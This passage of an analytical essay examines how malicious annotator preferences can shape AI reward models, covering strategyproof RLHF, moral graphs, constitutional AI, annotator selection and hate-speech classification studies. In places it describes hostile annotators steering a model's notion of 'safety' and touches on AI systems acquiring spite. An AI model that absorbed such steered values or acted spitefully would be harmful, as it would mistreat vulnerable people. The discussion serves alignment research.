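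In another of their proposals, each respondent must justify her ranking by how well the answers satisfy principles on a fixed menu. The system learns to rate answers on each principle separately, and then learns how to combine the ratings. Even if the menu includes no hostile principle, a hostile respondent can pick "safety", much as the residents in the hostel example could say "traffic". If enough respondents do this, the system will learn to rate answers that keep homeless people away as safer, including on other questions. The malice would then be harder to find, because it would be part of how the system rates safety. Conitzer and colleagues report no experiments with either design.

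Annotators may misreport their ratings to get their way. Suppose two annotators give an answer 6 out of 10, and a third thinks it deserves 3. If developers use the average, the third annotator can lower the result from 5 to 4 by reporting 0 instead of 3. If they use the median, the result is 6 either way, so he gains nothing by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends this idea to a whole training procedure, which is strategyproof if no annotator can do better by misrepresenting his preferences, whatever the others report.

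Such rules make annotators' answers more honest, but that doesn't help if the honest answers are malicious. An annotator who wants a model to insult a minority has no need to lie. Using the median limits one such annotator's influence, since a single extreme rating barely moves it, but a majority of such annotators controls the median.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, collect values from users instead of rankings. Each "values card" describes a value that someone holds, and a moral graph links the cards. Each link records that one card is wiser than another in a particular context. For a question about homeless people, one card might describe wanting to keep the streets orderly and another wanting to understand how someone became homeless.

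Unlike ordinary comparisons, the moral graph includes judgments of wisdom, which are close to second-order preferences because they concern which values to act on. Owen, who is ashamed of hating the hostel's tenants, might write a card about his fear of them and accept that another card was wiser. Developers could then set his hostility aside on grounds he accepted. Victor would rank his own cruelty as the wisest value on offer. If most participants disagreed with him, the graph would still favour kinder values, but that would be because most people held them. In a town where most people shared his view, cruelty could rank highest. A hostile participant can also describe his value as loyalty to his neighbours, in which case developers learn no more from his card than from a vote.

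Other projects use AI to help groups discuss their differences. Halpern and colleagues mention the Habermas machine, a mediator meant to help people reach shared positions, and methods for combining opinions into a consensus statement. A statement that both sides must accept is less likely to express contempt for either, but this does not protect people who are absent. For example, sixty villagers who all dislike B could sincerely agree on a polite statement explaining why he should get the medicine last.

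### Filters before and after the reward

Goodin's distinction between input and output filters was about governments. None of these AI researchers classifies their methods in his terms, but the distinction helps show where each method acts. Developers use something like an input filter when they choose annotators, tell them what to judge, or discard some of their choices. They use something like an output filter when they write principles the model must follow or train it to refuse certain requests.

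Tan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators from the people whom a harmful answer would affect most. Suppose a joke demeans a minority that makes up 5 of every 100 annotators. All 5 prefer an answer without the joke, as do 35 of the other 95, but the remaining 60 prefer the joke, so it gets the higher reward. If developers instead recruit half the annotators from the minority, only about 32 in 100 prefer the joke, and the answer without it gets the higher reward. The developers don't have to find out whether the people who liked the joke were malicious or hadn't noticed the insult.

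Choosing annotators this way is more practical than judging motives, and it draws on the knowledge of the people at risk. But it gives everyone in a chosen group more influence, including anyone hostile to a third group. It also requires agreement about who is at risk. When two communities each say an answer harms them, the choice of annotators may settle the dispute before the annotators compare any answers.

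The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* proposes ways to stop AI systems from becoming spiteful themselves. Human preferences are one possible source of spite, so developers could discard feedback that might select for it. They could also avoid rewarding AI agents for doing better than others, since such rewards let an agent gain from another's loss. This second proposal needs no information about annotators' motives, because developers can see from the training task whether they are rewarding relative success. The Center warns that a less spiteful AI might be easier for others to exploit, though it does not currently think this makes the effort harmful on balance.

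Written principles are the best-known output filter. In constitutional AI, as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, developers write a list of principles called a constitution, and the language model criticises and revises its own answers in light of them. A second model then compares pairs of answers using some of the principles, and its choices become training data for the reward model.

A constitution of this kind is less like a legal right than its name suggests, because its principles enter the training as choices between answers, in the same form as annotators' preferences. Suppose a model at first gives a forbidden answer half the time, and training makes the reward for that answer 5 units lower than for an acceptable one. If *β* is 1 in the idealised training, the model still gives the forbidden answer about 0.7 per cent of the time. Annotators who like the forbidden answer can also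 raise its reward again if they supply enough of the training data. The constitution therefore discounts malicious preferences heavily rather than excluding them, so Chang's objection to discounting malice applies. A separate program that blocked forbidden answers after the model produced them would be closer to a right, though it would protect people only from the answers it recognised.

### Who chooses what to exclude

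Excluding some preferences is hard to avoid. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) notes that a single AI probably cannot be fully aligned with any two people, because some of their desires will conflict, and that helping one person can mean harming another. It advises developers to know whom they are asking the assistant to serve, since this also determines whom it will not fully serve.

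Many researchers now favour pluralistic alignment, which tries to represent the range of values people hold. The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that some of these values have very large followings and conflict with the public commitments of the major AI companies. Leading pluralistic frameworks already exclude hateful or unreasonable answers, but developers may present the exclusion as a temporary departure from counting preferences. The paper argues that they should instead admit the exclusion openly and declare a fixed minimum standard, with commitments to accuracy, competence, honesty and the rule of law. This standard would rule out things such as caste segregation and domestic violence.

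Stating the standard openly is an improvement, because people can then argue about it. But the four commitments are an odd basis for excluding cruelty. Where the law imposes segregation, an accurate, competent and honest assistant could help an official enforce it, unless "the rule of law" already includes equal treatment. If it does, the exclusion depends mainly on equality, and developers should list equality by name. The standard also excludes preferences because of their content, and not everyone who supports caste segregation does so out of malice. Some may believe that their religion requires it. Developers can still refuse to build a model that endorses segregation, but they should justify the refusal by the harm segregation does, since they don't know its supporters' motives.

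Developers currently make most of these decisions. Conitzer and colleagues quote the inventors of constitutional AI as saying they wrote their first constitution "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research. A later project, Collective Constitutional AI, asked the public for input. Public input makes the choice of principles more legitimate, but a hostile majority may choose principles that don't protect a minority, just as it may exclude a minority from constitutional rights.

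Whoever controls the filter could also abuse it. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers who "correct" annotators' answers for psychological biases might use the corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. A filter for spite could be misused in the same way. If annotators keep rating a company's answers as misleading, the company could decide that they resent it and drop their ratings. Outsiders would find this harder to detect than a council's refusal to count someone's ballot, unless the company published how many ratings it had removed and why.

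### Inferring motives from text

Developers could try using a language model to identify malicious annotators from their writing. The closest evidence comes from attempts to recognise hateful language. *Manufactured Divisiveness* (2026) examined posts from seven covert influence campaigns on social media. Three experts labelled borderline items as hateful or merely divisive, and all three agreed on only 63 per cent of them. Pairwise agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.37 and 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

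The study also compared the experts with nineteen language models. One expert agreed more closely with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.71) than with either of the other experts. The models differed mainly in how readily they called something hateful, and neither larger nor newer models converged on one answer. Better models alone are therefore unlikely to solve the problem. They could predict each expert's answers more accurately, but developers would still have to choose which expert to follow.

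*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found a similar pattern in HateXplain, a dataset for detecting hate speech. About 43 per cent of the disagreement among its annotators was over whether a post was hateful or only offensive. The study trained one version of BERT, an older language model, on the majority's label, a second on the whole spread of labels and a third on each annotator's labels separately. All three did badly on the disputed posts, but the third had a lower average confidence when it was wrong, about 0.50 compared with 0.71 for the first. A developer could use that uncertainty to send doubtful cases to a person, though the experts' disagreement suggests that a person may not settle them either.

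Both studies concern hard cases, and people probably agree much more about open calls for violence. But the studies measure only agreement about whether a text is hateful, and motives are harder to judge. An annotator who writes "the roads there can't cope" may be hiding her hostility, as the residents in the hostel example could, and someone who writes angrily about a group may be a victim of one of its members. A model that looked for hostile words would therefore miss malicious people who word their views carefully, and would penalize others for being honest and blunt.

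Developers have an advantage over a council because they can write the questions. They could ask the same annotators about a hostel for students and an otherwise identical hostel for refugees, as the Supreme Court in *Cleburne* compared the group home with other buildings. Suppose an annotator picks the discouraging answer for half the questions about students and for nine in ten about refugees. Her choices depend on who the residents are, but they don't show why, since she may believe that refugees commit more crime. The developers could include the crime figures in the question and see how much of the gap remains, without having to trust her explanation.

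Developers could also ignore motives and train the reward model to treat the refugee hostel and the student hostel alike wherever the facts are the same. This would remove the effect of the annotator's hostility on those answers, along with the effect of any honest mistake about refugees. It would be wrong when the difference between the groups matters, for instance if the refugees need an interpreter and the students don't. Developers would have to decide which differences are relevant, but they could publish and defend that decision without accusing any annotator of malice.
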